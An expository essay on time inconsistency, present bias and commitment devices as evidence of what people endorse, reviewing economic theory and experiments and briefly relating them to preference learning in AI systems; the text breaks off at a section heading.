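# Commitment devices, self-control and time inconsistency as evidence of what people endorse

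## Doing, planning and endorsing: the three kinds of evidence

People often plan one thing, do another when the time comes, and regret it afterwards. Economists call the underlying pattern time inconsistency, meaning that a person ranks the same dated options differently at different times without having learned anything new. Some people expect this of themselves and use commitment devices, which are arrangements that make it harder or impossible to change their minds later. They join savings schemes that hold their money until shortly before Christmas, or give a friend authority over their cigarettes. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study these devices partly because they seem to be evidence of what a person would endorse on consideration, which is hard to observe directly. The quality of that evidence matters to anyone who designs pension rules or software that learns from its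 users.

In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling described a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal in self-disgust, swears that this time he means it, and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. Suppose this man smokes every day, sincerely plans each Sunday to stop on Monday, and regrets nearly every cigarette afterwards.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether a man prefers smoking to not smoking: what he does, what he planned or bound himself to earlier, and what he says afterwards. Suppose that within one week he puts a packet of cigarettes down the waste disposal, goes to some trouble to buy more, and then says he wishes he hadn't. Buying them suggests that he prefers smoking, but his earlier attempt to stop himself and his later regret suggest that he prefers not to smoke.

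*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reports earlier American figures showing that between 70% and 74% of smokers said they wanted to quit. In 2006, an estimated 44.2% of adult smokers stopped for at least a day while trying to quit. Estimates of the share of attempts that succeeded in a given year ranged from under 5% to 7%. Saying that one wants to quit takes no effort, so the 70% alone is weak evidence that smokers endorse quitting. The 44.2% is stronger evidence because going a day without cigarettes does take a smoker some effort.

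### What he does

Economists traditionally infer preferences from behaviour. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would rationalise a person's observed actions, and distinguishes them from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Treating the two as the same often does no harm, but the paper lists five circumstances in which they are more likely to differ: passive choice (the person just lets a default stand), complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. The last applies to every decision to smoke, and marketing probably does too.

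Behaviour still has considerable strengths as evidence. A smoker gives up money and health to smoke, which is more than he gives up to make a resolution to quit. But a purchase at eleven at night reflects both his tastes and whatever pressures he felt at that moment, and we can't separate the two from the purchase alone.

### What he planned, and how he bound himself

Many changes of mind have nothing to do with self-control. A person who wants dinner at seven but not after breakfast is not in conflict with himself. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrated the difference with a hotel room. Normally, if he knows he will want to watch a film tonight, he makes sure the room has a television. When self-control is at issue, he asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch, and he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. "I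 now prefer to frustrate my later preferences," he wrote. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had described the problem more formally as a person dropping a plan even though everything he expected about his future desires and means turned out to be right.

Paying for the disconnected television is evidence of the wish, because the person has acted on the plan and spent money on it. But whether a purchase counts as a commitment device depends on the buyer's motive. Bryan and colleagues define a commitment device as an arrangement by which people make some of their own later choices more expensive, perhaps infinitely so, in order to carry out a plan they are in danger of abandoning, and not as a strategic move against someone else. An opera season ticket is a commitment device if a woman buys it to make herself go, but not if she buys it to keep her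 husband away from the football. Bryan and colleagues conclude that choice data alone cannot identify a commitment device, and that one has to find out why the person made the choice.

They also sort these devices by how severe the penalty is. A hard commitment imposes a real penalty, such as a savings account whose owner loses the interest after missing an instalment, and at the extreme it removes an option. A soft commitment imposes only a psychological penalty. Their example is an ordinary savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation".

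A commitment device that works as intended shows a person's long-run preference, which is how they rank the options while all of them are still in the future. On Sunday, for example, a smoker might prefer a smoke-free Tuesday to a Tuesday with cigarettes. A reflective preference is what a person endorses after careful thought. The smoker's long-run and reflective preferences may well coincide, but a person can rank future options without thinking carefully about them.

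As a boy, Schelling saw a film about Admiral Byrd, who had toughened himself against the cold in childhood, and resolved to sleep with one blanket too few. Every night a cold boy woke up, cursed the boy who had removed the blanket and resolved to put it back the next day. But every evening a warm boy made the decision, and he left the blanket off. The long-run preference was stable and the boy acted on it every night, but it may not have been wise. Decades later Schelling still did not know whether both boys would have been glad of the arrangement if the Antarctic dreams had come true. He suspected that memories of discomfort are unreliable, so a firm resolution may show only how easy it is to be brave when the danger is remote. He had similar doubts about people who starve themselves out of vanity and occasionally decide to have a good meal in good company.

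### What he says afterwards

Regret, or its absence, looks like the natural tie-breaker. Schelling opened his 1982 lectures with a scene from an early sound film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is at stake and plainly begs them to stop, but they ignore him. When the story resumes he bears no grudge, and hardly anyone watching thinks the sailors did wrong.

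Ahab's later calm is persuasive because he suffered the burn himself and now lives with the result. Most hindsight is weaker evidence. The smoker who says he regrets a cigarette has just had one, so he speaks when his craving is lowest, and he may be speaking to a wife who wants to hear it. Schelling noticed the same bias in himself. He sided with the person who had set the alarm over the one who refuses to get out of bed, but observed that he wrote only when he was awake, so the self who might prefer bed had nobody to speak for it.

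### From a reversed choice to a preference worth serving

A common argument about self-control, used in economics and more recently in machine learning, derives a recommendation from the smoker's behaviour in four steps, each of which requires an assumption.

1. A person chooses one thing in advance and the opposite when the moment arrives. *This assumes that nothing relevant changed in between, so that both choices rank the same options.*
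2. The later choice was a lapse. *This assumes that the person judged the costs and benefits at least as well beforehand as in the moment.*
3. The earlier plan, or the commitment device that the person paid for, expresses what they endorse. *This assumes that they bound themselves for the sake of self-control, and that the ranking they held at a distance would survive reflection.*
4. A policy or an algorithm should therefore serve that preference. *This assumes that an outsider can work out the preference from the data, and may act on it while the person is asking for the opposite.*

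People are quick to call the later choice a lapse, and an example from Bryan and colleagues shows what this overlooks. Before a ten-mile training run, Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend 1,000 dollars if she walks instead of running. Let B be the true benefit of running the distance and C its true cost. Before she sets off, she believes that the benefit exceeds the cost (B₀ > C₀), but she correctly expects to think otherwise on the road. Once she is running, she believes that the cost exceeds the benefit (B₁ < C₁), so without the contract she would walk.

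The contract helps her only if two conditions hold. The penalty must be big enough to keep her running (B₁ + 1,000 > C₁), since otherwise she walks and loses the money as well. And the Rachel who signed must have been right that running was worth it (B > C). If she was wrong, a contract that works as designed makes her do something that was not worth doing. Whether she was right or wrong, an observer sees only that she signed and then ran although she would rather have walked. Those choices don't show which Rachel was better informed. Bryan and colleagues think it natural to suppose that the Rachel who is running knows more about how painful running is, because the memory of pain fades. They remark that the literature rarely discusses this possibility.

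The smoker is an easier case than Rachel. He may learn from craving how bad it feels to abstain, but he learns nothing from it about lung cancer, so the planner is not obviously the one missing information. Smoking is therefore a poor example to generalise from. Even with smoking, Schelling allowed that some attempts to quit may be so sure to end in relapse that giving in is better than a fruitless struggle.

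A commitment isn't always evidence of what a person endorses. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, worry that economists are too quick to attribute commitments to self-control. Shoppers who buy snacks in small packets, when large ones would be cheaper, might be trying to limit how much they eat, but they might equally be wrongly predicting, every week, that they won't want many snacks at home. Strotz had also noticed that people who buy on credit bind their later selves, often in order to enjoy something now.

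The next question is whether to serve a preference once someone has found it. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging people's welfare by their long-run utility, which leaves out the extra weight they give to whatever is immediate. Bryan and colleagues describe the same standard but call it just an assumption, and one that is difficult to test. Schelling asked the question from the position of a friend. Someone makes you promise to frustrate him later, and to ignore him if he then releases you from the promise. When he does release you, must you keep the promise, and may you?

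### From Strotz to Laibson

The oldest well-known commitment device appears in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew bind him to the mast and orders them to tighten the knots if he begs for release. Strotz opened his article with this passage. He argued that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not follow the plan that looks best today, unless he discounts all future dates at one constant rate. A person who foresees this can precommit, or can consider only plans that he will actually follow. Strotz's evidence was mostly everyday observation, some of it about himself. He took his university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used. He also remarked how human it is to resolve to quit smoking after the weekend.

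People had noticed such habits before. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* recounts that the economist Alfred Marshall saw that the poor preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts over keeping a cheaper stock at home. Strotz went further by deriving the need for commitment from the way people discount delayed rewards. Economists did not take this up at once. In the 1970s George Ainslie developed a theory of impulsiveness in psychology, and the philosopher Jon Elster wrote about Ulysses as a case of imperfect rationality. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists had discussed inconsistent plans without dealing directly with self-control. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, described smokers who carry no cigarettes of their own and so pay the "higher" price of cadging them.

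The idea took hold in economics through David Laibson, whose 1994 dissertation O'Donoghue and Rabin treat as the turning point. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson drew on evidence from Ainslie and others that people discount the near future steeply and the far future gently. He took a simple formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe altruism between generations and applied it to the successive selves of one consumer. A consumer who foresees her own impatience will want assets that she cannot quickly turn into cash, such as a house or a pension. Laibson counted $28.5 trillion of domestic assets in American households at the end of 1994, more than two-thirds of them illiquid. These illiquid assets could serve as commitment devices, but Laibson noted that people also hold them for their returns and to spread risk. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that illiquid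 assets pay a premium, so even people unaware of their own impatience might buy them.

### Why builders of learning systems care

The same inference now matters to software developers working on value learning, which tries to have a machine work out what people value from evidence about them and act accordingly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this from observed actions. The programmer assumes some way in which preferences produce behaviour, and the algorithm uses that assumption to infer a reward function, a numerical score for how much the person wants each outcome. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the outputs that people rate or rank highly. IRL thus relies on what people do, while RLHF relies on a kind of endorsement, though one that people often give on the spot.

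Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. Algorithms that learn preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose the best option apart from some random noise. Random slips average out with enough data, but the smoker's slips all go in the same direction. A learner that treats them as noise will infer that he values smoking, and more observations will only make it more confident. It may also predict his behaviour very well, but Evans and colleagues point out that a model can do that and still fail to identify what a person values. A shopping service built on such a model would offer the smoker cigarettes when he is most likely to buy them, and its sales would be high even though he wishes to quit.

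Their remedy is to have the algorithm assume that people can hold false beliefs and be time-inconsistent, so that it can interpret some purchases as giving in to temptation. This helps only to the extent that its assumptions correctly identify those purchases.

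## How discounting produces reversed choices

The smoker's Sunday resolutions and Schelling's disconnected television both involve a person who ranks the same two options differently as they get closer. Economists model this with a discount function D(x), the weight a person gives today to something that will happen x days from now. In this model, a person values a plan by multiplying each day's utility (enjoyment counts as positive, effort as negative) by the weight for that delay and adding up the results. Whether the person later sticks to the plan depends on the shape of D.

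Most of the literature uses one of these shapes:

- Exponential discounting: D(x) = δ^x. Each extra day of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic discounting: D(x) = 1/(1 + kx). The weight falls sharply over the first few days and then ever more slowly, and k sets the steepness.
- β–δ discounting: D(0) = 1, and D(x) = β × δ^x for every later day. Whatever isn't happening now loses the same extra fraction, and beyond that the discounting is exponential. Present bias means that β is below 1.

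Suppose someone can choose between 100 dollars now and 110 tomorrow, and also between 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 on day 31. Assume for now that each dollar gives one unit of enjoyment on the day it arrives. The table shows the value of each option today.

| Discounting | 100 now | 110 tomorrow | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.95) | 100 | 104.5 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
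| Hyperbolic (k = 1) | 100 | 55 | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| β–δ (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 100 | 77 | 70 | 77 |

The exponential discounter waits for the 110 in both cases. The other two take the 100 if they can have it now, but would wait for the 110 if both payments were a month away. If they can revise that second choice during the month, the hyperbolic discounter keeps to it for three weeks. On day 21 the two payments are worth the same to him (100/10 and 110/11), and after that he prefers the 100. The β–δ discounter switches to the 100 only on day 30, when it becomes available. With k = 1, delaying an immediate reward by one day halves its value, which is far too steep to describe anyone, but any positive k produces a reversal for some pair of rewards.

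### Why only a constant rate keeps plans stable

Strotz showed that only exponential discounting keeps plans stable. When a person chooses between a reward x days away and a larger one a day later, their ranking depends on the ratio D(x+1)/D(x), which measures how much an extra day's wait reduces a reward's value. As the date approaches, x shrinks to zero. If the ratio is the same at every x, the ranking never changes. If that constant ratio is δ, then D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ × δ, and D(x) = δ^x, which is the exponential function.

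If the ratio changes with x, some pair of rewards will produce a reversal. For the hyperbolic function in the table, the ratio is 1/2 when the smaller reward is available now and 31/32 when it is 30 days away. Dividing 100 by 110 gives 0.91, which is between the two, so the person prefers the 100 when it is available now and the 110 when the 100 is 30 days away. With β–δ, the ratio is β × δ on the day the smaller reward is available and δ on every earlier day, so reversals happen only on that day. The result applies to weights that depend on how far off something is. Someone who cares less about everything after a fixed calendar date, such as their 70th birthday, can still keep to their plans, however unevenly they weight different dates.

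Schilbach (2020) points out in *Psychology and Economics*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that an exponential discounter has no self-control reason to want a commitment device.

Exponential discounting also fits badly with how people treat short delays. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a man who cares just 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, his weight on this day next year would be 0.99^365, or 0.026, so he would care almost 40 times as much about today. Even a gap of 0.1% a day compounds to a weight of 0.69 after a year. That might be plausible for the coming year, but it would also mean caring only 69% as much about the eighth year from now as about the seventh, and they don't believe anyone does. They conclude that any noticeable impatience over a few days is enough to reject the exponential model.

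Choosing between the hyperbolic and β–δ forms is harder. Psychologists working with animals proposed the hyperbolic form in the 1960s and 1970s, and economists adopted β–δ largely because it is easier to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin now think β–δ also describes behavior better, because nearly all of the inconsistency arises in choices between now and later. Their evidence is that experimenters often find little departure from exponential discounting when they add a short delay before every option, so that nothing arrives immediately. β–δ predicts this result, whereas a hyperbolic discounter should still show some departure. This evidence is indirect, and O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that hardly anyone has compared the two forms directly.

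### A morning run

Suppose a morning run takes a man 6 units of effort and makes him feel better the next day, which is worth 8 units to him. His β is 0.7 and his δ is 1, so present bias is his only source of impatience.

The evening before, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β multiplies both. The run is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, and he plans to go. In the morning the effort is immediate, so β multiplies only the benefit. The run is now worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, and he stays in bed. That evening the next morning's run is worth 1.4 again, so he can go on indefinitely planning to run and then staying in bed.

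One of Rachel's two judgements about her ten-mile run was mistaken about how much the running would hurt. The man, by contrast, learns nothing overnight, and the figures 6 and 8 are correct both times. β can't affect the ranking in the evening, but nothing in the arithmetic makes the evening valuation the right one.

He breaks his plan only when the cost of the run lies between β times the benefit and the whole benefit, which here means between 5.6 and 8. He would go on an easier run and would never plan a harder one. So in any single reversal of this kind, the cost and the benefit are fairly close. Without β, the skipped run was worth 2, and no run with a benefit of 8 that he plans and then skips could be worth more than 2.4. The losses get large when he faces the same choice every morning, or several times a day, as a smoker does.

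On the evening before, he would give up as much as 1.4 units of that evening's enjoyment to guarantee the run, provided he expects to skip it otherwise. Even a small fine would get him out of bed, as long as it reduced his enjoyment that morning by more than 0.4 units.

### Why choices about money are poor evidence

To estimate people's β, researchers compare their choices when all the options are in the future with their choices when one option is immediate. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, describe the usual method, which uses money. The experimenter asks what sum today would be just as good as 50 dollars in a month, and what sum in a month would be just as good as 50 dollars in two months. Suppose the answers are 40 and 45. If a dollar is always worth the same to the person, dividing the first answer by the second gives β, in this case 0.89. Many subjects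 have answered such questions inconsistently, mostly in the direction of present bias. Meier and Sprenger (2010), for example, found that about 45% of their subjects were inconsistent, with 80% of the inconsistencies in that direction.

Some of this may have nothing to do with impatience. A subject may doubt that the later payment will come, or not want the bother of collecting it. Andreoni and Sprenger tested the role of risk. When the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving, their subjects preferred the earlier one. When the chances were 50% and 40%, the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the earlier one, but subjects became more patient. A preference for certainty can therefore look like present bias. Augenblick and colleagues cite three sets of experiments that controlled carefully for trust and inconvenience, and in all of them the average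 inconsistency in choices about money almost disappeared.

A deeper problem with using money to measure discounting is that people can borrow and save. Discounting applies to when someone enjoys or suffers something, which needn't be when a payment arrives. If a very impatient woman can borrow at 2% a month and is offered 100 dollars today or 110 in a month, she should choose the 110, borrow 100 and spend it today. A month later she repays 102 and has 8 dollars left. If a perfectly patient woman earns 2% a month on her savings and is offered 100 today or 101 in a month, she should take the 100 and save it, because it will grow to 102. The impatient woman therefore chooses the later payment and the patient woman the earlier one, and their choices reveal only the interest rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that time preferences are irrelevant to such choices unless the subject is short of cash,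 and they doubt that most subjects are.

But subjects don't always behave as this argument implies. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that many don't choose the payments that would make them richest, and that nobody knows exactly what they are doing instead. When Coller and Williams (1999) explained the borrowing argument to subjects and told them the outside interest rates, the subjects' choices changed only slightly.

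Choices about money may also be more informative when people are short of it. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, studied 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families. The students took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. Their money choices also predicted their weight, smoking, drinking and school results better than their food choices did. Cheung and colleagues suggest that better-off subjects in other studies may not have had serious self-control problems. A teenager without a bank loan also probably spends money when he gets it, which would make a payment much more like consumption. Either way, the absence of present bias over money among American undergraduates is weak evidence about whether they would go for the run.

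### Dividing up tedious work

Augenblick and colleagues avoided the problem by having people divide work between dates. A subject can't borrow or save a tedious task, and does it on a known date. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. Subjects received a single payment in the last week, 100 dollars if they finished everything and 10 dollars if they didn't, so their decisions affected when they worked but not what they earned. One job was to transcribe rows of blurred, meaningless Greek letters, and the other was to clear four rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

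In Week 1, subjects used sliders to divide each job's tasks between Week 2 and Week 3 at five exchange rates. Depending on the rate, a task on one date might count as half a task on the other, or as one and a half. In Week 2, with the earlier batch due that day, they made the same decisions again without seeing their first answers. A random draw then picked one of the twenty decisions for them to carry out. Every week they had to do ten tasks of each job before deciding, so they knew how dull the work was.

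Comparing the two weeks identifies β. In Week 1 both batches of work lie in the future, so β multiplies both and drops out. In Week 2 β multiplies only the later batch, which therefore looks lighter than it did in Week 1. Turning a shift in tasks into a value for β also requires knowing how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up, which the exchange rates show.

On average, subjects assigned 26.59 tasks to the earlier date when they planned ahead and 24.12 when that date arrived, a cut of about 9%. The estimate of β for effort was 0.89, clearly below 1, and was similar for the two jobs. With these estimates and a one-for-one exchange rate, a person who planned 25 tasks for each week would do only 21 or 22 of the first batch on the day and postpone the rest.

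The same people also divided 20 dollars between visits to the laboratory, at various interest rates, and received any immediate payment in cash. Their β for money was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays the calculation included, and the 0.99 estimate was not distinguishable from 1. By the study's cut-off, 56% of subjects were present-biased about effort and 33% about money. A person's β for money was almost uncorrelated with their β for effort (−0.05). The two should have been positively correlated if each person had one general level of impatience that affected every choice.

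In Week 4, before a second round of work, Augenblick and colleagues offered a commitment device. Subjects could have the random draw favour their advance decisions nine times out of ten, or favour the decisions they would make on the day. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 subjects in the main analysis chose to favour their advance decisions. That count alone is weak evidence, because if all 80 had been indifferent and tossed a coin, 47 or more would have chosen commitment about 7% of the time. Subjects' behaviour in the first round, before the offer, is stronger evidence. Those who later committed had cut their immediate work by 3.58 tasks on average, and the others by 0.89. The estimated β was 0.84 for those who committed and 0.97 for the others. The two groups' choices about money did not differ reliably.

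People put off work for reasons besides present bias. In an effort experiment, the economist Matthew Gibson found that present bias could not be the only cause and that over-optimism fitted the results. But someone who had misjudged the tasks would have little reason to want to be bound, so the link between putting off work and wanting commitment favours present bias as the explanation for the Berkeley data.

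At a price of 25 cents, 91% of subjects preferred flexibility to the commitment device. But the device was worth very little to them, since it would have held a typical committer to three or four extra tasks in the earlier week, about three minutes' work, and much of that work would otherwise have fallen a week later. Augenblick and colleagues are themselves reluctant to read much into the prices.

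The decision to commit is also less independent of the original plan than it looks. Subjects made it in Week 4, when all of the remaining work was at least a week away, so they chose from the same distant viewpoint as when they made the plans. They had already seen themselves change their minds once, which gives their choice some weight. Still, it shows only that the long-run preference was stable and that some people cared enough about it to tick a box, not that they would endorse it on reflection. The published version of *Working over Time* (2015) reports the same pattern for money, effort and commitment.

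### What the pooled estimates show

Andreoni and Sprenger (2009) devised the slider method for dated payments in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, and many researchers have since used it to estimate β. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) gathers 220 of these estimates from 28 articles. About 77% of them are below 1. The paper estimates the overall average at 0.95, which combines an average between 0.98 and 0.99 for money with one between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort.

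The effort figure comes from only 24 estimates in nine studies, and it depends on how one corrects for selective reporting. If researchers tend to leave out results that show no present bias, the least precise studies should report the strongest bias, and among the effort studies they did. Imai and colleagues tried three corrections. Two gave a β for effort of 0.90 and 0.93. The third, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, gave 0.99, or almost no present bias. They report 0.90 to 0.93 as their conclusion and describe the selective reporting as modest. That seems reasonable, since no single correction works best on every kind of data, but nine studies are too few to be sure.

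They also found more present bias in estimates for money when subjects received the "immediate" payment before the session ended than when it came later the same day. This fits the view that the "present" in present bias is very short, and it may explain some of the disagreement between money experiments.

A newer paper, *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* by Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), pools 86 studies ("quasi-hyperbolic" is another name for β–δ). After a correction for selective reporting, β for money is 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For non-monetary rewards, which include more than effort, β is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86), with no sign of selective reporting. So present bias over money is probably real but small, and present bias over things people directly enjoy or dislike is several times larger.

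These differences determine whether the man goes for his morning run. With the Berkeley estimate of 0.89 for effort, the run is worth about 1.1 that morning, and he gets up. At 0.75 it is worth exactly zero, and he could go either way. The 0.7 in the example implies slightly more present bias than the pooled average for rewards other than money, but is well inside its interval.

Laboratory estimates of present bias for effort may also be too low. In the Berkeley experiment, each decision made on the day had only a 9% chance of counting, so a subject who moved work to the following week was choosing something that probably wouldn't happen. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared what they chose two days ahead with what they chose when the work was about to start. He found far greater present bias when the consequence was immediate and certain,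 as it is for a man deciding at six in the morning whether to get out of bed, than when it was uncertain.

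## How well people predict their own later choices

The man who plans a run every evening and stays in bed every morning has a β of 0.7. That doesn't determine what he expects to do, so economists use a second number, his believed β, for the β he thinks his later self will have. If he is sophisticated, his believed β is also 0.7. If he is naive, it is 1, and he expects to carry out whatever he now plans. If he is partially naive, it is between 0.7 and 1, because he knows he will be tempted but underestimates how strongly.

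The run costs him 6 units and brings him 8, so he expects to go if he believes his β is at least 6/8, or 0.75. If he believes it is 0.72, he correctly expects to stay in bed, and he would pay something to guarantee the run. If he believes it is 0.8, he expects to go and sees no point in paying for a guarantee.

With a believed β of 0.8, the same man can look naive about one run and sophisticated about another. He expects to skip any run that takes more than 6.4 units of effort, but he actually skips any that takes more than 5.6. Without a commitment device, he would skip both a run that takes 6 units and one that takes 7, but he would pay to commit himself only to the second, because he expects to do the first anyway. So one decision to buy or refuse a commitment device is weak evidence of how well he knows himself in general.

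### A report to write and a film to see

Self-knowledge doesn't always help. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares three people with identical long-run preferences. One is time-consistent (β = 1). The other two have a β of ½, one naive and the other sophisticated. None of them discounts the future in any other way.

In the first example, each person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better every week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of enjoyment. The report brings the same later benefit whenever they write it, so only the film they miss matters. In the second example there is no report. Each person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another.

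| | Writes the report on | Uses the coupon on |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Saturday 1 (misses a film worth 3) | Saturday 4 (sees a film worth 13) |
| Naive | Saturday 4 (misses 13) | Saturday 3 (sees 8) |
| Sophisticated | Saturday 2 (misses 5) | Saturday 1 (sees 3) |

The naive person puts off the report one week at a time because he gives future losses half the weight of present ones. On the first Saturday, missing today's film would lose him 3 units of enjoyment, while missing next week's seems to lose him only half of 5, so he goes to the cinema and expects to write the report next week. On the second Saturday he compares 5 with half of 8 and does the same. On the third he compares 8 with half of 13 and goes again, so he has to write the report on the fourth Saturday and miss the best film.

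The sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that she would go to the cinema on the third Saturday, so her choice on the second is between losing 5 now and losing 13 in two weeks. She gives the later loss half weight, which makes it 6.5, so she writes the report. Because she knows on the first Saturday that she will do this, she lets herself see the first film.

With the coupon, the same foresight hurts her. She knows that on the third Saturday she would take the film worth 8 rather than wait for the one worth 13. On the second Saturday, waiting is worth half of 8, so she would take the film worth 5. On the first, waiting is worth half of 5, so she uses the coupon on the worst film. The naive person wrongly expects to hold out for the best film, so he waits until the third week.

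O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that naive and sophisticated people can both lose a lot even when β is very close to 1. A naive person loses only a little each time he postpones an unpleasant task, but he may postpone it many times. A sophisticated person who expects to give in at the end gives in slightly earlier, and because she foresees that too, she gives in earlier still. They warn against taking these results too literally. A little uncertainty about her own future behaviour might keep the sophisticated person from giving in so early, and the naive person might learn from experience. They aren't confident that he would, because people who know that they always underestimate how long projects take still underestimate the current one.

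Foreseeing part of one's present bias may not help either. Suppose the person with the report has a real β of 0.5 but believes it is 0.65, so he foresees 70% of his present bias. On each of the first three Saturdays, he puts off the report because he expects to write it the next week. On the second, for example, he predicts that a week later he will prefer losing 8 to losing 0.65 × 13 = 8.45. He ends up missing the film worth 13, as he would have if he had foreseen none of his bias.

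### Paying people to forecast their own work

To measure naivety, researchers need to know what people plan to do, what they expect to do, and what they actually do. Suppose a woman chooses to do 40 tasks next Tuesday at a given wage, but when she can choose again on Tuesday, she chooses 36. The difference is her present bias. She was naive if she forecast at the outset that she would choose 40, and sophisticated if she forecast 36. A forecast of 39 would mean she anticipated roughly a quarter of her bias.

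In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 people choose, over seven weeks, how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and predict their own future choices. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. They mostly failed to predict this. According to an abstract on Rabin's website, the individual estimates imply that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias, which would put believed β at about 0.97 or 0.98. Participants also wanted less work when they had just finished some, but that is an error about future tastes and has a different cause.

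Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found much more self-knowledge. They ran a three-day online experiment and analysed 80 participants, having excluded people with incomplete or erratic answers. The participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later day, and had predicted a gap of 10%. Depending on the model, their β for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79, and the β they believed they had was between 0.80 and 0.88. These estimates imply that people understood roughly 60% of their bias. About three-quarters of them predicted its direction correctly.

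The estimates are imprecise, however. The gap between real and believed β was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with full sophistication. In the models Cerrone and colleagues prefer, believed β was also not reliably different from 1, so the data are consistent with full naivety too. Only their simpler comparison of task numbers gives reliable evidence that people expected to do fewer tasks on the day.

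The two experiments also differ in ways that make their disagreement hard to settle. Augenblick and Rabin paid for all the work after it was finished, so they had to assume that people have the same β for money as for effort. When Cerrone and colleagues applied that assumption to their own data, β and believed β moved closer together (0.71 and 0.74), which made participants look more self-aware than they were. If the assumption had the same effect in the earlier experiment, it can't explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little self-awareness. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded participants of their forecasts before the final choice, which might have encouraged them to stick to those forecasts and made naive people look better at forecasting.

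If the reward for an accurate forecast is large, a sophisticated person can deliberately forecast a lot of work so that she later has to do it to collect the money. Cerrone and colleagues therefore offered only 20 pence, paid if one randomly chosen forecast was within two jobs of the real choice. About 87% of forecasts were that close. But the average gap between participants' actual and predicted present bias was only about 0.2 jobs, well within the two-job margin, so they had almost no financial reason to predict their bias accurately.

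Cerrone and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Fedyk (2024), who extended the design to forecasts about other people. Her participants predicted other people's present bias better than their own. They evidently understood present bias in general but did not apply it to themselves, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin had suspected happens with unfinished projects.

Barcellos and Carvalho (2012), in *Self-Control Awareness and Intertemporal Choice Behavior*, tried to change people's self-awareness instead of measuring it. They had about 3,400 Americans divide 500 dollars between two cheques a month apart, with interest on the later one. Beforehand, some participants read about an experiment in which half the subjects chose an apple over crisps for the following week, but only a fifth chose the apple when they could eat it straight away. In the main comparison, where the first cheque was a year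 away, these readers chose later cheques that were 8–16% larger than other participants did. Barcellos and Carvalho infer that some people had been at least partly naive about their self-control. This evidence is indirect because they never asked participants to predict their own choices, and the readers may have picked up that the researchers approved of patience.

### Paying for a gym and not going

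The best-known evidence from ordinary life is DellaVigna and Malmendier's (2006) study of members of three health clubs in the Boston area. As Schilbach summarises their data, customers could pay a monthly fee of more than 70 dollars for unlimited use or 10 dollars a visit, so the monthly fee saved money only for people who went more than seven times a month. Most customers chose the monthly fee, but in their first year they went 4.3 times a month on average, paying about 17 dollars a visit.

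Crawford (2014), in *Now or Later*, argues that gym members who had correctly predicted their own behaviour wouldn't have joined. On his account, a naive person joins because he expects to exercise often, but present bias then keeps him at home. Schilbach points out that a sophisticated person might also choose the monthly contract. Once she has paid, each visit is free, and saving 10 dollars at the door may get her there on a day when she would otherwise stay in. She knowingly pays more per visit to go more often. Someone looking only at the contract and the number of visits can't tell her from the naive member.

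How members ended their contracts points more towards naivety. On average they paid for 2.31 months without a visit before cancelling, which cost them more than 160 dollars at these prices. A membership that no longer gets someone to the gym isn't working as a commitment device. Cancelling resembles writing the report: it takes a little effort now and saves money later, so a naive person can put it off every month, believing he will do it the next. Crawford adds that members who waited longer to cancel had also overpaid more in their first months, as one would expect if naivety caused both. Some members may have forgotten to cancel, or meant to go back. We also can't tell from the figures whether members overestimated their self-control or how much they would enjoy the gym.

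### What a naive plan is evidence of

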